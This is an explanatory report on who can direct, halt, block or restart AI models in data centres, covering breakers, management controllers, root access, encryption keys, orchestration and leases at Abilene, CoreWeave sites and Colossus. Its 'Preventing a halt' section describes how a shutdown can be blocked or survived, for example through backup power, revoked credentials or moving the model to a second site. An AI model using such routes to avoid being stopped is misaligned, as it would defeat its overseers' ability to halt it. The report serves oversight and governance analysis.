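# Who controls an AI data centre: physical operations, root access, firmware, keys and orchestration

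## The layers of control in an AI data centre

An AI data centre is an industrial building full of servers that contain accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Other equipment supplies the servers with electricity, cools them and connects them to the outside world. Separate companies often handle three jobs there. A *facility operator* runs the electricity, cooling and physical security. A *cluster operator* administers the servers, the network between them and the software that assigns work to them. A *model operator*, usually an AI company, chooses which model runs and who may use it.

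The question of who controls a site is therefore better split into four: who can direct the system (make it do a particular piece of work), who can halt it, who can prevent somebody else from halting it, and who can restart it afterwards. An electrician at a circuit breaker can halt a model instantly but cannot direct it. Companies keep most contracts and access lists secret, so part of any answer has to be inferred from technical manuals. These show what an administrator can do on a given type of system, but not who holds the password at a given site.

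### Power, cooling and racks

Electricity normally arrives from the grid at high voltage, passes through a substation and reaches a distributor that feeds the rest of the building. According to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, batteries carry the load when the grid fails, and diesel generators take over if the failure lasts more than a couple of minutes. A utility that disconnects a data centre may therefore not stop any computing until the fuel runs out. The facility operator is better placed to stop it, because the breakers between the backup supply and the servers are inside the building, but neither the operator nor the utility can tell a server what to compute.

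Whoever controls the cooling has a slower and riskier way to halt the machines. Most data centres stay between 18 and 27°C, according to Pilz and Heim, and hotter air wears out hardware and raises the risk of fire. The densest AI racks also need liquid pumped past the chips. If somebody closes the valves, the servers must soon slow down or shut down to avoid damage.

Coolant leaks show how many ways there are to shut off a single rack. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of accelerators, publishes a description of which systems respond to leaks in its GB200 and GB300 racks, each of which holds 18 "compute trays" (in effect, servers). When a compute tray leaks, a small controller on the tray starts a shutdown timer. When the cluster operator's software detects a leak across the rack, it cuts the output of the rack's power shelf and notifies the building's control system, which opens the breakers to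 the rack and closes its coolant valves. If a leak affects a whole row, the building system cuts power to every rack in it. The cluster operator's equipment can therefore shut off the tray and the shelf, while the facility operator's equipment can shut off the rack and the row.

A technician at the rack can pull out a cable or a disk. Whether they can do more depends on how well the owner has locked down the machine. Google (2024) removes or disables exposed ports, encrypts stored data and puts some racks in locked enclosures. If a rack door alarm goes off as someone opens a server's case, Google's software can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work to other machines, including ones in another data centre. Google concludes that an intruder who reaches a machine cannot extract any data, but this is the company's account of its own defences and does not apply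 to every site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, notes that the makers of commercial accelerators do not design against physical attacks.

### From the management controller to the user

The power to direct a server begins with its *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board through which administrators can remotely switch the server on or off and reinstall its software. The controller runs on *firmware*, the low-level software built into chips and boards. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that attackers who take over a controller can disable the checks on what software a server starts with and alter data on attached storage. The controller works independently of the operating system and stays active when the server is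 shut down, although SecurityWeek notes that it needs mains power. Whoever controls it can therefore stop the server, restart it or change what it runs until someone cuts the mains power.

Manufacturers keep some influence over a data centre's firmware without being on site. They mark their firmware using a secret *signing key* so that the hardware can recognise it as authentic. Where the hardware enforces this check, whoever holds the key determines which firmware a customer can install.

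The next layer is the operating system, or a hypervisor, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones. An administrator with *root*, meaning unrestricted rights, can start and stop programs, replace one model with another and, on an ordinary machine, copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two techniques are meant to limit this power. *Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep data in use unreadable to whoever runs the machine, and *attestation* gives a remote customer a signed statement of which software the hardware is running. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect a model even after an attacker has taken over the host server. They find that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor for part of this protection. The administrator could still switch the machine off, even if the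 model and its data were kept completely secret.

*Orchestration*, the layer above the individual machine, is the software that assigns jobs to machines. Many clusters use Slurm or Kubernetes, and Google uses its own system, Borg. NVIDIA's Mission Control, a package for running its clusters, has one side where administrators install operating systems, update firmware and manage power, and a separate side where users submit jobs. Administrators have access to almost every layer of the machines, while someone with a user account can direct the cluster's work without any of that access. The layout for GB200 racks lists ten control machines in total, so a few computers control a very large number of others.

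Engineers call this commanding part the *control plane* and the part that does the work the *data plane*. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives launching a new virtual server as an example of the first and the running server as an example of the second. Control planes are more complicated and fail more often, so AWS aims to build systems that carry on in their existing state when something they depend on fails, an approach described in its *Static stability*. Disabling the control plane can therefore leave a model running while removing the usual means of stopping it.

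*Encryption keys* govern access to stored data such as model weights. Whoever holds the keys can stop a machine from reading the weights but cannot choose what a model does with a user's question. By default, Google owns and manages the keys that encrypt data in its infrastructure, but cloud customers can create and manage their own (Google, 2024).

The top layer is the service through which users reach the model, such as an app or a programming interface. At this layer, the model operator decides who can use the model, how much they can use it and which version they get. The operator directs the system in the ordinary sense, but may have no access to the servers' firmware or the building.

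### Why the trades are separate

Electrical and cooling staff use a *building-management system*, which reads sensors and operates valves, breakers and fans. NIST, the US standards institute, classes such systems as operational technology, meaning computing that acts on physical equipment. Their control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, sometimes too fast for a person to respond reliably. Mistakes can injure or kill people, so staff cannot safely switch high-voltage equipment off and on the way a cluster administrator can often reboot a faulty server.

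The two groups also use different networks. NVIDIA recommends a firewall around the message server that links them, to keep plant traffic and computer traffic separate. NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* allows the cluster's software only to *request* that the building system cut a rack's power or coolant, and the building system makes the final decision. An AI agent may likewise only propose a coolant temperature. NVIDIA advises contractors to check each proposal against preset limits and to fall back to a safe setting if the proposals stop. The two groups must also agree in advance on an identifier for each rack, because a leaking rack will not be isolated properly if the labels don't match.

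Wong (2020) observed in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* that most of the developers who rely on Google's data centres had never visited one. AWS says its staff carry out all operations through secure interfaces that give them temporary credentials, and that anyone who wants to enter a building must specify which layer they need to access and accept a time limit. Google's Joe Kava complained in Silicon UK's *How To Break Into A Google Data Centre* that a building's owner often does not employ the team that operates it.

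AI racks draw far more power, so the people who run the building and the people who run the computers have to work more closely together. In Data Center Frontier's *Roundtable* (2025), Phillip Marangella, the product chief of EdgeConneX, which builds and runs data centres for other companies, explained that the company has documented the operational boundaries between itself and its customers. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's Mission Control draws on the building system to take available power into account when it places jobs.

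The separation was already imperfect. Claroty (2026), a security company, studied more than 750,000 devices in large data centres and found that nearly one in five were "one hop" away from a system that makes outbound connections. It also found that 88% of building-management systems communicated over insecure protocols. Claroty sells protection against such weaknesses, and being one hop from a connected system does not amount to a break-in. Even so, the figures are evidence against assuming that only people on site can operate the plant.

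### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one company controls every layer. Google comes close. It designs many of its data centres, its server boards and a security chip called Titan, and it checks the software each machine starts with. It also runs the orchestration and the system that identifies users, and manages the default encryption keys. In such an arrangement, the answer to all four questions is the same company, although different teams within it may hold different powers.

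The second arrangement is *colocation*, in which a company rents space, power and cooling in another company's building and installs its own servers there. The tenant directs the servers, and the landlord has no password to them. But the landlord controls the generators and can stop the servers by cutting the power. Google also uses colocation, and adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the landlord's security.

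In the third case, known as cloud computing, a company rents servers that another company administers. A customer may have root on a virtual server while the cloud company keeps control of the hypervisor and the management controller beneath it, so root does not necessarily mean full control of the machine. AWS says that its operators have no technical means of reading customer data on its main virtual-server service, but AWS still runs the control plane that creates and removes the virtual servers.

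A cloud company can also combine the second and third arrangements by putting its servers in a leased building and renting them out. Stargate Abilene in Texas works this way, with a developer, a cloud company and an AI lab on one site. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that about 60% of data centres were in company-owned buildings and the other 40% were colocation. They had the impression that large AI clusters were mostly in company-owned buildings, but they had little data on AI in particular.

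### Stopping one model on 1,000 servers

Suppose somebody wants to stop a model that is answering users' questions on 1,000 servers. At 18 servers to a rack, they fill 56 racks. The weights sit in encrypted storage, and each group of servers has loaded a working copy into memory. Operators rarely publish how long stopping a model takes, so the speeds below are inferences from how each mechanism works.

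| Action | Usual holder | Speed | Precision | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers to the racks | Facility operator | Immediate | A rack or row, with everything in it | Slow: restore power and cooling, start the machines in order, reload the model |
| Switch servers off through their management controllers | Cluster operator | Seconds to minutes | A single server | Remote, but each server must start up and reload |
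| Remove the job from the scheduler | Cluster operator or model operator | Seconds to minutes | One model; other work continues | Submit the job again and reload |
| Disable the encryption key | Whoever manages the key | Often no effect until the next restart | All data under that key | Easy while the key exists, impossible after its deletion |
| Revoke user access | Model operator | By the next request, or when a credential expires | A single user upwards | Restore the permission |

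Cutting the power is the bluntest method. Opening one rack's breaker shuts off 18 servers, under 2% of the model's capacity. To shut down the whole model, the facility operator would have to open the breakers for 56 racks, which would also stop any other customer's work in them. The management controllers lose power along with the servers. To bring the racks back, the plant staff restore electricity and coolant, and then the cluster administrators restart the equipment. According to NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration*, they start the switch trays that connect the accelerators first and the compute trays second, while the management software confirms that each tray has its latest updates. Nobody can load the model until these steps are finished.

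Administrators who switch servers off through their controllers can turn them back on remotely, because the electricity stays on. However, this stops whatever job each server is running, and orchestration software may respond by restarting the model on spare machines. Removing the job prevents this restart, because the scheduler no longer has an instruction to keep the model running. This is the cleanest way for a cluster operator with a working control plane to stop one model.

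The key differs from the other layers in that disabling it has a delayed effect. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that when a server attaches an encrypted disk, AWS uses the customer's main key to unlock a second key, which the server's hardware keeps for as long as the disk stays attached. Disabling the main key therefore doesn't affect the running server, but any later attempt to attach the disk fails until the customer makes the key usable again. Our model would likewise keep answering questions from the copy in memory, perhaps for weeks.

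Other software checks its key more often. Camunda's *Key state behavior*, which covers a business-automation service with no AI model in it, says that disabling the key freezes all operations on a running cluster. Operations resume when the customer re-enables the key, but permanently deleting it makes the cluster permanently unusable. Whether a disabled key halts an AI model therefore depends on how the operator built the service. Disabling a key also has more effect when combined with another method. If the key holder disables the key and the facility operator then cuts the power, the facility operator cannot bring the model back by restoring the power unless somebody has another readable copy of the weights.

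Revoking access is the least disruptive of the five and the easiest to target. In Google's system, every request from a user's device must carry a credential, which a central identity service verifies. The operator can shut out one person, one customer or everybody. The model stays loaded and the machines stay on, so the operator's own staff or automated programs could still use it. Revoking access might therefore satisfy a government that wanted to end public use of a model, but not one worried about what the model itself was doing.

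### Preventing a halt

Every layer from the electricity supply to the user's login has to work before a stopped service can return, so whoever controls any one layer can usually delay a restart. Blocking a halt is harder, and there are only a few ways to do it. Batteries and generators reduce the effect of the utility cutting power. If the building system does not act on the cluster's requests to cut power, the racks stay on, though administrators could still shut down the servers. A cluster operator can cancel the credentials of a colleague or customer who is about to stop a job, and if two people must approve sensitive commands, either can block the other.

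None of these stops an electrician who has already reached the right breaker from cutting the power. An operator defends against that with a second site. Google can move work to another data centre, which protects its customers from a fire or an intruder, and the same ability would let a model survive a shutdown of the building it was running in. A landlord, a utility or a court with authority over one building may thus halt every server inside it while the model's users notice little more than slower replies. To know in advance whether a shutdown would stop the model, an outsider would need to find out where else the operator keeps the weights and whether it has spare servers there to run them.

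## Stargate Abilene: a developer, a cloud company and an AI lab on one site

Stargate Abilene is an eight-building data centre in west Texas where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains and runs models. Oracle, a software and cloud company, owns the chips and rents the buildings from a joint venture between the developer Crusoe and two investment firms. The buildings are on a campus of the energy company Lancium.

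The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, puts the computers' power capacity at 824 megawatts (MW), their computing capacity at just over a million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an older NVIDIA accelerator) and the capital cost at $31.2 billion. These figures are partly extrapolated. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to the customer. Epoch assumes that the last two were running by November, because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had seven months before it opened.

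Crusoe's side usually describes the campus as a 1.2-gigawatt site. This is compatible with the 824 MW figure, which covers only the computers. In Epoch AI's *Data centers*, an overview of 99 sites, cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to the power the computers need.

### From the land to the lease

Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment and advisory firm, for the first two buildings. Paul Hastings (2024), Crusoe's law firm on the deal, described a 206 MW data centre that Crusoe would design, build and manage. The same partners then financed six more buildings, which Husch Blackwell, another of Crusoe's law firms, called the second phase of a $15 billion venture. Crusoe has the operating role. The other two partners are investors, and nothing public suggests that their staff operate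 any equipment.

The early announcements did not name the tenant. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) mentioned only a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" with a long-term lease on the whole first phase. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl*, earlier reports had identified the tenant as Oracle. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports a 15-year lease and financing of $9.6 billion in debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion in equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl.

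Oracle is thus Crusoe's tenant and OpenAI's supplier. The contract between Oracle and OpenAI is not public, so outsiders don't know how much notice Oracle must give before suspending service, or whether OpenAI may send its own staff into the data halls. OpenAI has no known lease with Crusoe, so if the cooling failed, OpenAI would presumably have to complain to Oracle, and Oracle to Crusoe.

Crusoe will soon have a second cloud company, Microsoft, as a tenant next door. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Microsoft took two further buildings that Crusoe had originally planned for Oracle and OpenAI, after NVIDIA and Meta had reportedly shown interest. Epoch projects that the buildings will hold 672 MW of Microsoft's computers by late 2027. Elsewhere, OpenAI has leased from a landlord directly, without a cloud company in between, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases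 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. A direct tenant can negotiate its own terms on power and access.

Abilene's electricity supply would make the site harder to shut down from outside. Epoch's images show a 200 MW substation, enough for the first two buildings, and a 1 GW substation that looked complete by July 2026. They also show a gas-turbine power plant beside Building 2. If the grid operator disconnected the campus, the turbines might keep part of it running for as long as gas arrived. Epoch's entry does not name the company that operates the turbines.

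### Oracle's staff in Crusoe's buildings

Oracle's recruitment suggests that work at Abilene is divided less neatly than the lease alone would imply, with Crusoe's employees looking after the building and Oracle's looking after the servers. While the first phase was under construction, Data Center Dynamics found Oracle advertising there for a senior manager of data-centre operations, three site leads, a commissioning engineer and a physical security manager. Oracle also wanted at least 35 technicians, plus several more for the night shift, and all applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles.

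Any company with that many accelerators needs technicians. The other posts are closer to a landlord's work, since commissioning engineers typically test power and cooling equipment before a building opens, and physical security is normally the facility operator's job. According to Data Center Dynamics, Oracle appeared to run the data centre, but Paul Hastings had described Crusoe as its manager. Epoch also treats Oracle as the chip owner rather than the facility operator.

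All three descriptions could be true if Crusoe runs the plant and Oracle controls the data halls, but this is a guess. Job advertisements show whom a company wanted to hire, so they don't establish who now has the key to an electrical room. They are still good evidence that Oracle has people within reach of the racks, who may be able to cut the power to a rack by hand without Crusoe's help.

### What a customer with root can do

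Oracle's largest customers rent *bare metal*, according to Nathan Thomas, senior vice-president of product management at its cloud business, in Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure*. A bare-metal customer gets whole physical servers with no hypervisor and runs its own software to manage them. OpenAI is one of Oracle's largest customers, so it probably rents bare metal at Abilene. Neither company has published the arrangement. Oracle's documentation shows what a bare-metal customer can normally do, but OpenAI may have negotiated different terms.

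A bare-metal customer has root access. According to Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ*, it chooses the operating system, logs in with its own cryptographic key and can install its own hypervisor. So OpenAI could load, replace or delete a model on a server without asking Oracle.

The customer can also stop, reboot or terminate a server through Oracle's web console or API. Stopping shuts the machine down but keeps it reserved, and Oracle still charges for most GPU servers while they are stopped. Terminating returns the machine to Oracle and cannot be undone, but the customer can keep the boot disk and use it to launch another server.

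The racks that Oracle began delivering to Abilene in 2025 are NVIDIA's GB200 model, in which 72 accelerators work as one machine. According to Oracle's *GPU Memory Cluster and Memory Fabric*, only customers who have reserved dedicated capacity get some extra controls over these racks. They can launch a whole rack with a single command. They can also declare a server or an entire rack defective when Oracle's monitoring finds nothing wrong. Oracle's reason, given in *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud*, is that customers are often the first to notice subtle faults in accelerators.

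Oracle's claim that none of its software runs on a bare-metal server has an exception. When a customer starts a GB200 cluster from one of Oracle's ready-made system images, an Oracle program on the servers can configure the software and collect measurements from the accelerators. A customer that wanted no Oracle code on the same servers as its models would need to supply its own image. It is not known whether OpenAI does this.

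### What Oracle keeps

Root access covers only the server itself. In Oracle's design, a separate *cloud control computer* connects to each server, and all traffic through the server's network card passes through it. Carne's *First principles baking security into the cloud* explains that this computer checks every packet and decides whether it goes to another of the customer's servers, to an Oracle service or to the internet. The customer can't see this computer or log in to it. Oracle could in principle use it to isolate a server without switching anything off. A model on that server would stay loaded but receive no questions and send no answers.

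Oracle also runs the faster links between accelerators. It sets up the switches inside each GB200 rack and the network between racks, and its software continually compares their settings with what the customer asked for and corrects any difference. According to Oracle's *Creating GPU Memory Clusters*, a customer who wants to change which accelerators in a rack can communicate must either delete the cluster and start again, or idle the work on the rack and ask Oracle to make the change. Tomás reported in *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* that the finished campus would link hundreds of thousands of accelerators on a single network. Running the links gives Oracle power over training in particular, because if it disabled them, individual servers would still work but a training run spread across thousands of them would fail.

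Oracle can also cut power to a server remotely. According to an Oracle security guide, the management controllers on its own line of ordinary servers let an authorised administrator switch off the machine, create user accounts and attach remote storage. Carne adds that Oracle designs its boards so that the power can be cut regardless of the state of the server's software or firmware. If the same is true at Abilene, a customer with root could not block the command. But NVIDIA designed the GB200 racks, so their boards may work differently.

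#### Resetting the firmware

Carne's account gives bare-metal customers a surprising amount of freedom over firmware. They can alter almost any of it, including the code on network cards and disks. This creates an obvious danger for the next customer, who might receive a server with malicious firmware still in place. Oracle deals with this by erasing and rewriting the firmware every time a server changes hands:

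1. A security chip, which Oracle calls the *root of trust*, starts before the rest of the server. It obtains a verified copy of the management controller's firmware from Oracle's control plane, erases the controller's storage using electrical signals and writes the clean copy.
2. The management controller restarts from this copy. It then erases and rewrites the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor.
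3. The processor starts, and Oracle's routines replace the firmware on the network cards, disks and accelerators.

The first step does not rely on any firmware that the previous customer could have changed. If the process fails, Oracle's security team investigates before any customer gets the server. Only Oracle's control plane can reach the root-of-trust chip. A customer may therefore change the firmware while it has the server, but Oracle decides what the server starts from afterwards.

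Customers seem to have less freedom with the GB200 racks, because the servers, accelerators and switches must all run compatible firmware. Oracle's *GPU Memory Fabric Firmware Pinning* describes how a customer can choose a firmware bundle from Oracle's list, which overrides Oracle's automatic upgrades. Oracle cannot install a different bundle until the customer has terminated everything on the rack, and nobody can cancel an installation once it has started. Pinning protects a long training run from a surprise update, but it is a rule in Oracle's own software, which Oracle could presumably change.

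#### If OpenAI and Oracle disagreed

Oracle's identity system must also approve the sender of every request to launch or terminate a server, because these requests go through Oracle's console or programming interface. If Oracle disabled OpenAI's account, OpenAI could no longer launch servers. Its engineers could probably still log in to servers that were already running, because the login keys are stored on them, and could then stop a model or delete its weights. Oracle would also have to block their network access to keep them out.

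In a dispute over whether a model should keep running, Oracle could therefore stop it within minutes, and OpenAI would have no technical way to prevent this at Abilene. OpenAI would have to rely on its contract and any copies of the model at other sites. If OpenAI wanted the model stopped, it could shut down the job, and Oracle would find it hard to restart the service without OpenAI's software and a readable copy of the weights. Crusoe could halt the computers against the wishes of both by cutting the power. Restarting the service would require power and cooling from Crusoe, the control plane from Oracle and the model from OpenAI.

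These are inferences from the way Oracle's cloud works. They would need revising if, for example, OpenAI had negotiated control of the management controllers.

### CoreWeave's servers in Core Scientific's buildings

CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, is in a similar position to Oracle's at Abilene. Much of its equipment is in buildings that belong to Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that has been converting its sites for AI. In February 2025 Core Scientific announced that CoreWeave had signed 12-year contracts for about 590 MW at six sites, worth a projected $10.2 billion. The largest site was in Denton, Texas, with about 260 MW.

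CoreWeave also pays for much of the construction. For the last 70 MW at Denton, Core Scientific agreed to contribute $104 million, about $1.5 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave took on the remaining capital cost. Both companies would therefore lose a great deal if Core Scientific, the landlord, used its physical ability to switch off the servers.

An AI lab that rents these servers deals with CoreWeave. In its *Shared Responsibility Model*, CoreWeave accepts responsibility for securing its data centres and keeping the power on, but at Denton it depends on Core Scientific for both. The lab's identity may not be public. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), a copy of Epoch's data, lists CoreWeave as the owner of 12,750 accelerators in Core Scientific's buildings at Dalton, Georgia. It lists OpenAI as the user but marks this as speculative.

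SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that CoreWeave, like Oracle, uses bare-metal machines. But in its managed Kubernetes service, CoreWeave keeps more control over them than Oracle does. It runs the Kubernetes control plane, including the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and maintains the operating-system images, drivers and high-speed network. The customer chooses which model to run and manages its own jobs, data and any extra software it installs. If the customer modifies one of CoreWeave's components, CoreWeave's automation reverses the change.

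#### Removing a faulty server

CoreWeave's software monitors each server for faults. When it finds one, it normally *cordons* the server, which stops the scheduler from placing new jobs there. The fault determines what happens to jobs already running, according to CoreWeave's *State transitions*.

If the severity of the fault is uncertain, the software waits for the customer's important jobs to finish. It then removes the remaining jobs, a step called *draining*, and either reboots the server or takes it away for repair. If the fault is known to be serious, such as broken hardware or overheating that slows the chips, the software starts removing jobs immediately. Jobs that the customer has labelled as needing a graceful exit get 30 seconds by default to save their work, while the rest are removed without a waiting period.

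A server that needs repair leaves the customer's cluster and returns to CoreWeave's fleet, and the software delivers a replacement automatically. Customers can turn on an option that adds the replacement before the old server leaves. Otherwise, the cluster may be one server short for 20 to 40 minutes. CoreWeave tests the old server before any customer can use it again, which takes about 48 hours if the server needs the full set of tests.

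The customer can postpone some of this. If a job isn't labelled as interruptible, a repair of uncertain urgency will usually wait until the job finishes. Customers can also cause a delay by accident, because Kubernetes counts a program that keeps crashing and restarting as running, and the software may wait for it indefinitely. The customer then has to delete the program or label it as interruptible. A server with a serious fault can still be removed immediately.

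CoreWeave and the customer can each cordon a server, but CoreWeave's automation may lift a cordon that the customer set with the standard Kubernetes command. It leaves the cordon in place if the customer used CoreWeave's own tool, at least until the server reboots. CoreWeave engineers can also start a reboot or removal by hand. The server's status message then shows the engineer's username, so the customer can tell that a person made the decision rather than the automation.

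This system shows how much CoreWeave can do to a server that a customer is using, although it is a poor way to shut down a model because it replaces broken machines to keep customers' jobs running. CoreWeave also controls the restart. Each server starts in CoreWeave's management cluster, where it receives its system image and the token that lets it join a Kubernetes cluster. If CoreWeave withdrew a customer's servers, the customer could not bring them back by itself, even if Core Scientific left the power on.

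### What colocation contracts allow

The contract between landlord and tenant determines when the landlord may use its physical control of the site. *Activating the Colo Model*, a guide to colocation agreements by the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers the relevant terms. It describes common practice, not what Crusoe agreed with Oracle or Core Scientific with CoreWeave.

The contract should define who may enter, how the landlord monitors the space and what the tenant may audit. Tenants commonly buy *remote hands*, a service in which the landlord's technicians do physical work on the tenant's equipment. These technicians may be allowed to unplug a server even if they have no password for it.

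*Service levels* set targets for things like power availability, cooling and response times, and typically give the tenant larger remedies for worse failures. Landlords usually cap their liability and exclude consequential losses. If a landlord wrongly cut the power during a training run, the tenant might receive only a credit or limited damages worth far less than the lost work. Compensation is therefore a limited deterrent, and a landlord probably has more to fear from losing a tenant on a 12- or 15-year contract.

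Landlords often want protection against a tenant that runs short of money. They may demand a deposit or advance payment, and some contracts let them suspend service or terminate the agreement if the tenant's finances appear to be deteriorating. Morgan Lewis advises tenants to insist on objective triggers for these rights and time to fix the problem. It also advises both sides to agree on who owns the equipment and to obtain waivers of *liens* (claims on property that secure a debt). Otherwise the tenant may have trouble removing its accelerators if either company goes bankrupt.

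Cloud companies reserve similar powers over their customers. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* allow it to disable services or suspend an account for non-payment. If a customer with reserved servers materially violates the terms, CoreWeave may immediately suspend the customer's use of them, and may also cancel the order from the end of that month with a partial refund. Credits for downtime cannot exceed half of the affected month's bill. These are standard terms from 2022, and a large AI lab would normally negotiate its own. Even so, a lab's model could go offline because of a payment dispute between the lab and the cloud company, or between the cloud company and its landlord.

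The landlord's powers in an emergency are less clear. Morgan Lewis covers emergencies under disaster recovery and *force majeure*, which excuses a company from its duties after events beyond its control, and recommends that the parties specify the landlord's obligations during a disruption. It does not describe a standard power to cut off a tenant. In practice, a landlord would be unlikely to wait for the tenant's consent before isolating a burning rack, and at sites that follow NVIDIA's design, the building system has final control over power and coolant anyway. The contract would matter more afterwards, in any dispute over who should pay and whether there had really been an emergency.

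### Chip owners and users at the largest sites

Epoch's directory gives some idea of how common this separation is. These are its five largest sites by the power capacity of their computers:

| Site | Power | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Separate user in the site's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | None |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
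| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta | None |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | Microsoft | None |

At New Carlisle and Abilene, which together have 42% of the five sites' power, one company owns the chips and another uses them. At most three of the five sites have the same owner and user. The number may be lower, because a site can have users that its name doesn't include. Microsoft rents computers to others, and SpaceX has leased capacity to Anthropic.

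The directory is less reliable on users than on buildings, because satellite images don't show rental contracts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that both the owner of the chips and their user may be unclear. In Globaia's copy, the entries for seven smaller sites list the same company as owner and user in two cases, different companies in three, and no user in two. Two of the three separate users are marked as speculative.

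Counting chip owners also leaves out the landlord. SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta, one of the two smaller sites where the owner and user match, occupies part of a building run by the data-centre company QTS. Other tenants share the building, so SpaceXAI controls the chips and the models but not the plant.

The arrangement at Abilene is likely to cover more computing in future. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes another site where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch projects that the site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, five times Abilene's current capacity.

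Google is the clearest contrast, although none of its sites is among the five largest. At a campus it owns, such as the one in Council Bluffs, Iowa, it can control every layer. It designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, develops the models. Google could decide internally to stop one of those models, and no lease or supplier contract would hinder it. But if Google refused, no landlord or cloud company could stop the model.

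This applies only to Google's own models. Google also rents computers to outside customers, so its ownership of a site does not show who is using the chips there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* therefore separately estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers use, including Google DeepMind. An outside customer with a model at Council Bluffs would depend on Google for everything that OpenAI gets from Oracle and Crusoe at Abilene.

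## Colossus: Anthropic's models in a rival's data centre

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX. SpaceX had become a competitor earlier in the year by acquiring Elon Musk's AI lab xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models. It also owns the chips at Colossus and apparently runs the building. At Abilene, by contrast, neither Crusoe nor Oracle has much to gain from a setback at OpenAI, because neither is a leading developer of AI models.

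### Why the two companies made a deal

Anthropic had too few computers, and its usage limits were already frustrating customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

SpaceX, by contrast, had computing capacity to spare. Axios cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it is unclear how much of this reflected weak demand for Grok. There may also have been a technical reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Musk's explanation was that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer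 Colossus 2. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a large tenant would spare it an embarrassing write-down on idle equipment.

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity of Colossus 1 at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Anthropic took space in Colossus 2 a few weeks later. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that most of the capacity was for *inference*, answering users' requests rather than training new models. By June the two sites were to supply about 325,000 GPUs, so roughly 100,000 were probably in Colossus 2. SpaceX was training Grok 5, a competitor to Claude, in Colossus 2 at the time, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

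### Three accounts of the lease

SpaceX has not published its contracts with Anthropic, so outsiders have to rely on SpaceX's prospectus, Musk's posts on X, and what Anthropic told its investors in October.

| Account | Monthly price | How long it could run | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public prospectus, 20 May | $1.25 billion | Through May 2029 | 90 days after either side gives notice |
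| Musk on X, late May | Not stated | "180-day lease" | About November 2026 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion | Through May 2029 | About November 2026: three months, then 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Into 2029 | April to June 2027: notice possible from January and March |

The deal at first looked like a three-year commitment, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the total cost on that basis. Musk objected a week later, writing that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and that the short term had been SpaceX's idea. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took this to mean that the lease was fixed for 180 days and could be cancelled only after that.

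The final prospectus suggests another reading, in which SpaceX and Musk were describing the same contract. It said neither side could give notice in the first three months, and adding the 90-day notice period brings the total to about 180 days. On that reading, the contract would run until 2029 if nobody cancelled it, but either company could leave after six months.

The companies then changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two sets of filings, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion and expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during the agreements' initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another, so in early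 December 2026 neither company can use the 90-day clause yet.

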